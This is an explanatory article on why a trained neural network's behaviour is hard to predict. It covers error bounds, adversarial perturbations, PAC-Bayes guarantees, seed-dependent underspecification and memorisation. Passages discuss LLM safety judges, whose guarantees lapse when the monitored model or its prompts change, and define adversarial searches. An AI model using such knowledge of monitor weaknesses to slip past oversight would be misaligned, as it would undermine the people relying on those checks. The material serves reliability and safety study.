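# Uncertainty about what a trained neural network will do: limits of generalisation, adversarial fragility and invariance

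## What is fixed and what is unknown in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its designers choose the architecture, which is the structure of the calculation, and a training procedure sets the numbers inside it, called weights. Networks range from thousands of weights to billions. After training, the weights are fixed, and the same input always gives the same output. Yet the people who trained the network often cannot predict its output for an input nobody has tried. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call this behavioural uncertainty. Their running example is an automatic emergency brake, which must stop the car for a real obstacle but not for one that isn't there, with no time for the driver to step in.

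### From an input to an answer

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels holds 784 whole numbers, each from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three such numbers for each of its 1,024 pixels, one each for red, green and blue.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. The input, a list of numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds up the results, usually with a constant. A very common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) writes the whole network as f_θ(x) = y, where x is the input, y the output and θ the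 full set of weights. The architecture and θ together fix the learned function, which is the exact mapping from inputs to outputs.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes a network small enough to work through on paper. It takes in two numbers, one after the other, and has to pick the smaller. It has ten weights, each +1 or −1 in the version that ARC wrote by hand. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the 3 goes first to two units with weights +1 and −1. They compute 3 and −3 and output 3 and 0, because a unit outputs 0 when its result is negative. Those outputs go back into the two units together with the 5. One unit computes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 and outputs 2, and the other computes 3 − 0 − 5 = −2 and outputs 0. The score for "the first number" is 2 − 0 = 2 and the score for "the second number" is 0 − 2 = −2, so the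 network correctly picks the first number.

The margin is the highest score minus the next highest, here 4. It shrinks as the two input numbers get closer, and when they are equal both scores are 0. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For this network it is the line on which the two numbers are equal, which is the correct place for it. As an input crosses the boundary, the scores change gradually but the answer changes abruptly.

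Networks in real use get their weights from training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a training set of examples labelled with the right answers. Developers set aside other labelled examples, the held-out set, to estimate how often the trained network errs. When ARC trained the ten-weight network instead of writing its weights, the decision boundary was very slightly off the line, and the trained network picks the wrong number in roughly 1 pair out of 13,000. A held-out set of a few hundred pairs would very probably contain no such pair.

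### Randomness and ignorance

Nothing in this calculation is random, so the uncertainty must lie with the observer. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, a tutorial on scientific simulations, separates aleatory uncertainty, which comes from intrinsic randomness in repeatable events, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing. His example of epistemic uncertainty is the permeability of a particular block of rock (how easily water passes through it), which has a definite value that the modeller does not know. A trained network's output on an untried image is also fixed but unknown. O'Hagan uses the term "code uncertainty" for doubt about what a program would produce if someone ran it. Hankin (2005), in *Introducing BACCO, an R Bundle for Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Output*, gives the example of someone at a terminal waiting for a run to finish,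 which takes 12 to 24 hours for his climate model. That person is still unsure of the result, even though the program and its inputs already determine it.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, even in a chatbot that gives different replies to the same question. The language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the replies vary because the program then draws one at random. O'Hagan's remedy for random simulations also works here. If the random seed, the number that starts off the draws, is treated as another input, the whole program is a fixed function. What counts as chance therefore depends on what the analyst treats as an input. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is chance to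 most people but a gap in knowledge to anyone who could measure the coin's full physical state.

Assessors still use probabilities when they describe networks. If a classifier errs on 3 per cent of images, that figure is the chance of drawing an image it gets wrong, since it gives the same answer every time it is run on a given image. Probability can also express ignorance of something that is not random. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine used it this way in 1947 for the rounding errors of early computers. They wrote that the errors are fixed functions of the inputs, but so complicated that "we best treat them as random variables" (quoted in Oates and Sullivan, 2019, *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*).

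According to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), "epistemic uncertainty" in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the weights, which more training data would reduce. This differs from behavioural uncertainty, because an assessor who knows every weight can still have little idea what the network does with a given kind of image. More training data would not help this assessor, because training on it would produce a different network.

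### One input and a whole region

Finding the output for one input takes one run of the network, often a fraction of a second. Knowing the outputs over a whole region of inputs is much harder, even with the network's formula. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) gives the example f(x) = exp(−sin²(3x) − x²). A computer can evaluate this function at any point in nanoseconds, but no simple formula gives the area under its curve between two points. To estimate the area, one has to evaluate the function at many points and assume something about its values between them. When Hennig and colleagues assumed a very smooth curve and the true one was rough, their error estimates were over-confident. The statistician Persi Diaconis asked the general question in 1988, in a line quoted in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (2017): "What does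 it mean to 'know' a function?" He could tell from the formula in his own example that the function was smooth and positive, but there was much else about it that he could not tell.

Rueß and Burton trace the difficulty with neural networks to their non-linear units. Without ReLUs, a network would collapse into a single set of weighted sums, and the coefficients would show how it behaves everywhere. But each ReLU is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off gives different weighted sums, so the learned function consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges. The difficulty also comes from the number of pieces, which grows exponentially with depth. ARC's trained ten-weight network has ReLUs but only a handful of pieces, and ARC went through them one at a time and derived the error rate of 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone. ARC more or less understood a network with 32 weights.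 As of January 2026, it had failed with a 432-weight network that has to find the second-largest of ten numbers, even though ARC had every weight and had worked out what several of the units compute. That network's accuracy, 95.3 per cent, can be measured by running it, but ARC could not derive the figure from the weights with as little computation as sampling requires.

Untrained networks have proved easier. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a wide network with random weights without running it, and more accurately than by sampling. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, according to the competition site AIcrowd, which opened a contest with ARC in June 2026 to improve on it. The contest announcement describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

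An average also leaves out the exceptions, which are what matter close to a given image. A colour pixel can have 256³ different colours, including its current one, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 × (256³ − 1), or about 17 billion, variants that differ from it in a single pixel. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 × 255 = 199,920. A computer testing ten thousand images a second would get through the greyscale variants in twenty seconds and the colour ones in about twenty days. Testing all 199,920 greyscale variants gives the network's output on each, so nothing about those outputs is left to infer. With changes to exactly two pixels, the greyscale image has about 20 billion variants and the colour image more than 10²⁰.

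Random sampling is a poor substitute for testing all 17 billion colour variants. If 1,000 of them changed the answer, a million random tries would have only about a 6 per cent chance of hitting even one. A deliberate search is far more likely to find one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, notes that harmful small changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance. An assessor also cannot safely assume that untested images get similar outputs to nearby tested ones. O'Hagan relies on that assumption for his simulations, and warns that a function which responds strongly to small changes needs many more test points.

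### Five gaps in an assessor's knowledge

An assessor may be ignorant of five things about a trained network, and closing one gap does little to close the others.

- How often the network errs on the kind of input it will receive in use.
- What the training examples reveal of it. A network can be wrong on some of its own training examples, and where it is right on them, that leaves open what it does elsewhere.
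- How it behaves close to a known input. Changing one pixel is enough to change some networks' answers.
- How it behaves under changes that should not matter, such as a slight rotation. A rotation can alter nearly every pixel, so the rotated image may not be close to the original at all.
- Whether the program that runs computes the same function as the one the assessor analysed, given that computers round their numbers.

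A classifier with a 1 per cent error rate could, for instance, have a misclassified neighbour one pixel away from every image it gets right. The held-out set would not reveal this unless it contained some of those neighbours.

### Stable answers and correct answers

"Close" needs a measure, and researchers mostly use three. The ℓ0 size of a change is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. Here are three changes to a greyscale image of only three pixels, with the values 100, 150 and 200:

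| Changed image | Change | ℓ0 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 153, 196 | 0, +3, −4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 100, 150, 250 | 0, 0, +50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 104, 154, 204 | +4, +4, +4 | 3 | about 6.9 | 4 |

The image with one pixel raised by 50 has the smallest change by ℓ0 size and the largest by ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size. A guarantee for every change of ℓ∞ size up to 4 does not cover that image, because its change has ℓ∞ size 50. In colour images, ℓ0 still counts pixels, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ use the separate red, green and blue values.

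The perturbation set contains the changed versions of an input that an assessor decides to consider, for example all images that differ from the original in one pixel. An adversarial example is a member of that set for which the network gives a different, wrong answer, and an attack is a search for one. Brau and colleagues note that the mathematics does not require malicious intent. A failed attack does not rule out adversarial examples among the inputs it did not try. A certificate is a computed guarantee that the answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the set around x, where f(x) is the network's answer on x.

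A network's answer can be stable without anyone being able to prove it. Brau and colleagues mention networks trained on heavily altered inputs, which may be hard to fool without offering any way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary. This makes it easy to prove that the answer is stable within that distance, but the distance may be tiny.

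A certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same across a set of inputs, whether or not that answer is correct. If the network mistakes a picture of a dog for a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will answer "cat" for every picture in the set. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything would have a certificate of unlimited size on every input. The choice of perturbation set matters for the same reason, since a change large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 should change the answer.

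Checking correctness requires labels, which most inputs lack. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated size of change. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and certificates exist for 600 of those and for 50 of the mistakes. Its certified accuracy is 60 per cent, because the certified mistakes do not count.

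An assessor starts with the error rate and the training examples, then searches near known inputs for inputs that change the network's answer. Where the search finds none, the assessor tries to prove that none exist. Next, the assessor checks for invariance, which means that a transformation such as a rotation leaves the output unchanged. Finally, the assessor compares the running program with the function that the proofs describe.

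## Estimating the error rate from held-out examples, and retraining to see what they leave open

Developers estimate a trained network's true error rate by running the network on the held-out set and counting the wrong answers. The true error rate is the probability of a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from those the network will receive in use. Developers cannot measure it directly, but the count puts limits on it.

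### From a count of errors to a bound

The developers first draw n examples at random from the inputs they expect in use, label them and set them aside. They then train the network and settle every remaining choice about it. Only after that do they run it on the n examples and count the errors, k. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a margin around the observed rate k/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate p satisfies

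|k/n − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Suppose the network makes 500 errors on 10,000 examples and the developers accept a 5 per cent risk of being wrong, so δ = 0.05. Then ln 40 is about 3.69, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. The interval for the true error rate is therefore 5 per cent plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The 5 per cent risk is a property of the procedure. If many teams followed it, each with fresh examples, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

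Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the number of errors, so it has to be wide enough for the most variable case, an error rate of 50 per cent. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of k errors in n independent trials, and using it narrows the interval for 500 errors in 10,000 to roughly 4.6 to 5.4 per cent. For an upper limit alone, the developers take the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, note that no tighter upper limit is possible, because this one is the exact worst case.

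The same reasoning applies to a test with no failures. A network with error rate p gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, that probability is about 5 per cent. So after n clean trials the developers can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. To claim fewer than one error in a million, they need about 3 million clean trials, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million. Even that error rate might be too high for the emergency brake that Rueß and Burton discuss, because a camera taking 30 images a second produces a million in just over nine hours.

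### Where the assumptions fail

The arithmetic holds only if the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use, are independent of one another, and had no influence on the network.

A change in the inputs breaks the match between the two distributions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The guarantees no longer hold if there is a change in the monitored model, its settings, its standing instructions or the mix of prompts it receives. The original count does not show how much worse the judge has become, so the developers have to label new examples from the new conditions.

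Examples are often not independent because they come in clusters. Ten thousand video frames from 100 drives may carry little more information than 100 separate images, since neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If only 100 examples are truly independent, Hoeffding's margin is about 14 percentage points. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that the words of a document are not independent either, so a standard bound has to count each document as one example, though documents often run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

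Reuse of the held-out set is harder to notice. If 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two classes, the best of them will probably get about 66 of 100 held-out examples right, although its true accuracy is 50 per cent. A developer who tries many versions of a network and trusts the best held-out score makes a milder form of this mistake. Replacing 2/δ in Hoeffding's formula with 2K/δ, where K is the number of candidates, corrects for this selection. With 10,000 examples, choosing among 1,000 candidates raises the margin only from 1.4 to 2.3 points, but the correction assumes that the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score. If each score influences the design of the next version, K has to include every version that other scores would have led to. The safest course is to keep a final set that nobody uses until the end.

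Even when all three assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the average error rate. If only 100 of the 10,000 examples show night scenes, the margin for night scenes alone is again about 14 points. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs that somebody picked because the network gets them wrong.

### Networks that fit random labels

Holding out examples leaves fewer labelled examples for training, and we cannot tell from a good score why the network does well. Learning theorists have tried to bound the true error from the training examples instead. This is difficult because training selects the weights for doing well on exactly those examples. It is the reuse problem on a much larger scale, because every function the architecture can express is a candidate.

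For a network with about 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each and 50,000 training examples, the correction for K candidates gives a margin of about 1,900 percentage points. Such a bound is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent anyway. Theorists therefore looked for better measures of capacity, the variety of functions that a type of network can represent. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions can match labels chosen by coin tosses. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) calls bounds based on such measures uniform convergence bounds, because they hold for every function in the class at once. These bounds would explain the success of neural networks if the effective capacity of real networks turned out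 to be small.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relation between image and label to learn. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the training settings. The table gives the results without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

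| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Networks could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about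 103,000 weights, far fewer than these networks have.

The result undermines explanations based on capacity because a capacity bound ignores the labels. The bound is the same for both Inception runs, which share an architecture and a number of examples. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points, so a valid bound must be at least 90, which makes it useless for the run with true labels, where the gap was 14. The same objection applies to uniform stability, a measure of how much the result of training depends on any single example, because it also ignores the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues similarly that if the effective class of functions were simple, the network could not have fitted random labels, and its training error would have been high.

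The explanation still fails when regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) is taken into account. Inception reached 85.75 per cent accuracy on true labels without any regularisation, against 89.05 per cent with it. Regularisation does have some effect, since AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when the training procedure penalised large weights.

None of this weakens the held-out bound. The test images exposed the memorising networks immediately, with scores of about 10 per cent.

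### Bounds from short descriptions

The random-label result leaves room for bounds that depend on the particular function that training found. One approach measures how briefly that function can be written down. Before seeing the data, the developers fix a code that turns strings of bits into networks. At most 2ᴸ networks have a description of L bits, so a network of that length counts as a choice among 2ᴸ candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

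true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This formula does distinguish between the two Inception runs. Recording 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all cannot have a much shorter description. With that many bits, the formula gives a margin of over 100 percentage points. A network trained on the true labels might be far more compressible, because those labels follow a pattern. A sharper version, the Occam's razor bound, uses the binomial distribution instead of the square root. Langford proved that this bound cannot be improved without extra information, according to *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025).

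PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this idea. The developers choose a probability distribution P over networks before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. The usual bound covers the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, although most developers deploy a single network with fixed weights. In place of L ln 2, the bound has the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. The divergence is small if many settings of the weights work well, since Q can then stay broad. If Q contains only one network, the bound becomes the description-length bound with a small extra term.

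Lamb and colleagues obtained some of the most recent results by compressing heavily. They took five existing safety judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, left those weights unchanged, and trained only a small add-on for each. The most compact add-on for one 8-billion-weight judge takes 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a collection of 300,567 labelled prompts and answers, 80 bits add about 1 point to the error bound in the formula above. An ordinary add-on takes at least 800,000 bits, which add 96 points before any training errors are counted. With a somewhat tighter inequality, the compact add-ons had guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, depending on the judge, while the ordinary ones had vacuous bounds in every test. However, the compact add-ons' measured error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 points higher. The description leaves out the base model, so the guarantee holds only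 if nobody chose or trained that model on the same examples. The description must also include any choice of settings, and recording which of five settings the developers picked takes 3 bits.

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an ordinary network without compressing it. They bound the error of a simpler substitute and add a bound on how often the two networks give different answers, which they can measure on unlabelled images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network had a measured error rate of 0.50 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 3.45 per cent with a compressed substitute and 4.83 per cent with a PAC-Bayes one. On CIFAR-10, the measured rate was 5.84 per cent and the corresponding guarantees were 35.06 and 28.13 per cent. A binomial held-out bound from 10,000 test images would be about 0.7 per cent for MNIST and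 6.4 per cent for CIFAR-10. Their lowest guarantee on CIFAR-10, 17.36 per cent, came from a substitute trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so it is also a held-out bound. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, was above 10²¹ per cent.

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports upper bounds of 9.4 to 10.3 per cent on the error rates of four small image classifiers, whose measured error rates were 1.0 to 2.6 per cent. Classical PAC-Bayes bounds for the same networks ranged from 148 to 358 per cent. In all four cases the new bound equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. Adding a fixed amount to the training error cannot give a valid bound for every network, because the networks that memorised random labels had almost no training errors but a true error rate of 90 per cent.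 The new bound can therefore be sound only if it depends on some condition that those networks would fail.

For language models, theorists usually bound the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next. In a typical case from Finzi and colleagues, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, and their bound implies that the loss on new text is at most about 1.8 nats higher. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 14 per cent for the correct token, and 3.8 nats to about 2 per cent. Even 3.8 nats is far better than the roughly 11 nats that would result from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. However, the bound applies to a slightly altered, lower-precision copy of the model, and it does not cover whether what the model writes is true or safe.

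*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) judges the best of these bounds "significantly weaker" than estimates from held-out data. They are most useful when labels are scarce, because every example can be used for both training and certification. In experiments with very little data, however, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found that the tightest guarantee came from setting aside 60 per cent of the examples for a binomial bound, though the network trained on the other 40 per cent had roughly twice the error rate of the PAC-Bayes network. Description-length bounds also help to explain why a network does well on new examples, which a held-out score cannot do. Like the held-out bound, they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution.

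### Retraining with a different seed

A training procedure can also return many different functions that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. For example, in a simple epidemic model, infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the first pair predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5 per cent. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

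To find out whether a network has this problem, developers retrain it several times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines all the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The developers check that the resulting networks score about the same on the held-out set, then compare them on stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that matters in use. If the stress-test results vary widely, neither the training data nor the held-out score determines that behaviour.

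D'Amour and colleagues did this with image classifiers, medical models and BERT, a language model with 340 million weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They also fine-tuned (trained further for a specific task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from a single pretrained network. The BiT copies differed in their seed and in how their new weights were initialised. For BERT, they trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task.

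| Network and task | Copies | Held-out result | Stress test | Stress-test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 | Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 |
| BiT, photographs | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 | Photographs with altered contrast | 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 100 | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each profession | 0.3 to 0.7 |
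| BERT, finding what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0 to 96.5% correct | The same correlation | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The standard deviation for ResNet-50 was over 20 times larger on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy with the best held-out score would not have helped, because held-out scores had no clear correlation with scores on altered photographs. The spread was much smaller for other changes, such as brightening, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so the amount of underspecification depends on the behaviour in question.

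In another test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds for each of three types of unit. All had similar held-out scores. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in the seed changed their decisions by different amounts, and mostly for different patients and times.

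The medical image results are more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also varied in accuracy within some skin types, but most of that variation could be due to chance because the groups of images were small. Only one skin type, with 798 images, gave some evidence of a real difference.

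More recent work on grammar found that results depended little on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared language models trained with three seeds across 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 training configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and 90% of gaps were at most 0.16. The larger gaps tended to occur on phenomena the models had learned less well. However, testing only three seeds would often miss an unusual outcome.

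By the rule for clean trials, if ten retrained networks all lack a certain fault, up to 26 per cent of training runs could still produce it, at 95 per cent confidence. Changing the seed also explores only some of the functions that fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, observe that different starting weights do not always lead to significantly different models. They added a training penalty that pushes several networks to respond to different features of the image. On a task of answering questions about images, they obtained three networks that gave the same answers on most training and validation data while relying on different parts of the image. So although a large spread between seeds proves underspecification, a small spread may only mean that the seeds led to similar functions.

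Retraining gives information about the training procedure. Developers can run the stress test directly on the network they deploy, but retrained copies show whether a good result was likely or lucky, and whether it will hold after the next update. They also show that test results for one network may not apply to another. Three million trials without an error support a claim about the network that was tested, and a copy trained with a different seed has to be tested separately.

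### Disagreement between equally accurate networks

Two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different inputs. In the ResNet-50 experiment, pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 16 per cent of ordinary test photographs, although their accuracies were almost identical. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, they disagreed on 51 per cent. Copies of BiT disagreed on 6 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 25 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

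In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of this disagreement. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the data about equally well. For each of five datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks. They varied only the initial weights in one group, only the order of the examples in another, only dropout (which switches off random units during training) in a third, and all three in a fourth. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set distance of the best, at most 3 points, and calculated ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two of these networks disagreed.

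Ambiguity reached about 50 per cent in some settings and mostly stayed below 20 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Different initial weights often caused more disagreement than the other sources, even though fewer of those networks were close to the best. The number of near-best networks is thus a poor guide to how much they disagree. An input counts as ambiguous if even one network out of 100 dissents, so the 50 per cent figure should be read with care. Adding networks can raise ambiguity but never lower it, whereas the average disagreement between pairs does not depend on group size in this way.

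When a network makes decisions about people, such disagreement means that the outcome of an individual case can depend on the seed. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes earlier research in which measures of fairness between groups varied substantially between training runs. An audit of one copy may therefore not hold for another. In industry the problem appears as "churn", when an updated model changes many individual answers without becoming more accurate. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn can disrupt other systems built around the old model's predictions.

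Developers can reduce the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses labelled validation examples to find regions where some of the models are biased, and corrects those models there. It also looks for pairs of models that disagree around an input and adjusts both models' predictions. In the paper's experiments, this made the models more consistent and kept their accuracy competitive. The validation labels are essential because models could also be made to agree on a wrong answer.

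### Ensembles and shared mistakes

Disagreement can also serve as a warning for individual inputs. An ensemble is a group of networks that all process the same input, usually with their outputs averaged. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures disagreement at an input by averaging it over all pairs of models. If seven of ten networks answer "cat" and three answer "dog", 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47 per cent. A system could refer such an input to a person.

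A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution over the weights to a posterior. To classify an input, the program draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages their outputs. The spread between these outputs indicates uncertainty, as disagreement does in an ensemble. For large networks nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so the spread also depends on the approximation.

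Both methods measure how much the answer varies among networks that fit the training data. This variation reflects uncertainty about the weights, not about behaviour, which would remain uncertain even if the developers deployed the whole ensemble. Disagreement can still be useful, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles are effective at detecting inputs unlike the training data. But they add that averaging is not guaranteed to beat a carefully chosen single network on stress tests, because some networks in the ensemble may behave badly on them.

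The serious weakness is that retrained networks can all make the same mistake. Two copies of ResNet-50 agree, on average, on 84.0 per cent of ordinary test photographs, but each is right on only 75.9 per cent. They therefore give the same wrong answer, judged by the dataset's labels, on at least 8.1 per cent. On ObjectNet they agree on 49.1 per cent of images and each is right on 25.9 per cent, so they share a wrong answer on at least 23.2 per cent, nearly half of the images on which they agree. BiT is much more accurate, but its copies also share a wrong answer on at least 22.7 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

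The pixelated photographs show the same weakness. The accuracy of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied by only a few points around an average of 19.7 per cent, but all of them had dropped from around 75.9 per cent. An assessor who looked only at the spread would have missed the drop, which was the larger part of the problem. The copies share an architecture and a training set, so anything that both favour, such as a shortcut in the data, will tend to appear in every copy.

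Networks from different developers are not fully independent either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence that systems with shared pretrained components tend to fail the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate language models make similar mistakes, which also affects the use of one model to judge another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82.

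*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such correlations need a baseline. Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 68 per cent. But if both always get the easier half of the questions right, and each has a 60 per cent chance on the rest, the figure rises to 76 per cent, even though their errors on the harder half are still independent. In forecasting, an event that nobody could have foreseen also makes every sensible forecaster err in the same direction. The correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore does not prove that the three models share a defect. The cause matters less to someone who relies on agreement as a sign of correctness, since the models would be wrong together either way.

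Training more copies of a network cannot expose a mistake that all of them share. That requires comparing their predictions with correct answers. Haghighat and colleagues identify examples whose labels none of the good models can predict. For each one, either the models have all learned the same error or the label is wrong, and a person has to examine the example to find out which.

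## Checking whether the training examples describe the learned function

The training examples may not show what a network has learned. A network that correctly labels every training picture of a dog may have memorised some of the pictures one by one, or learned from labels that are wrong. It may also rely on something that often appears with dogs, such as a lawn, or on a pattern in the pixels that people do not notice. Language models can also pick up a behaviour from training data unrelated to that behaviour.

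### Memorised examples

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise random labels, but networks trained on true labels memorise some examples too. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of a training example as

P(right on the example after training with it) − P(right on the example after training without it).

The probabilities are taken over training runs with different seeds. If 98 per cent of networks trained with an odd photograph of a bobsled classify it correctly, but only 8 per cent of those trained without it do, its score is 0.90. A typical photograph scores close to 0, because nearly all networks classify it correctly either way. A memorised example with a random label from ten classes scores about 0.9, because a network trained without the example gives that label about one time in ten.

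The check is therefore to leave examples out and retrain. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the training set, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each example is left out for about 30 per cent of the networks, so the same runs provide a score for every example.

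About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. In CIFAR-100, the score was above 0.25 for 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples. Memorisation was much rarer on MNIST, where the images vary less. Examples with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

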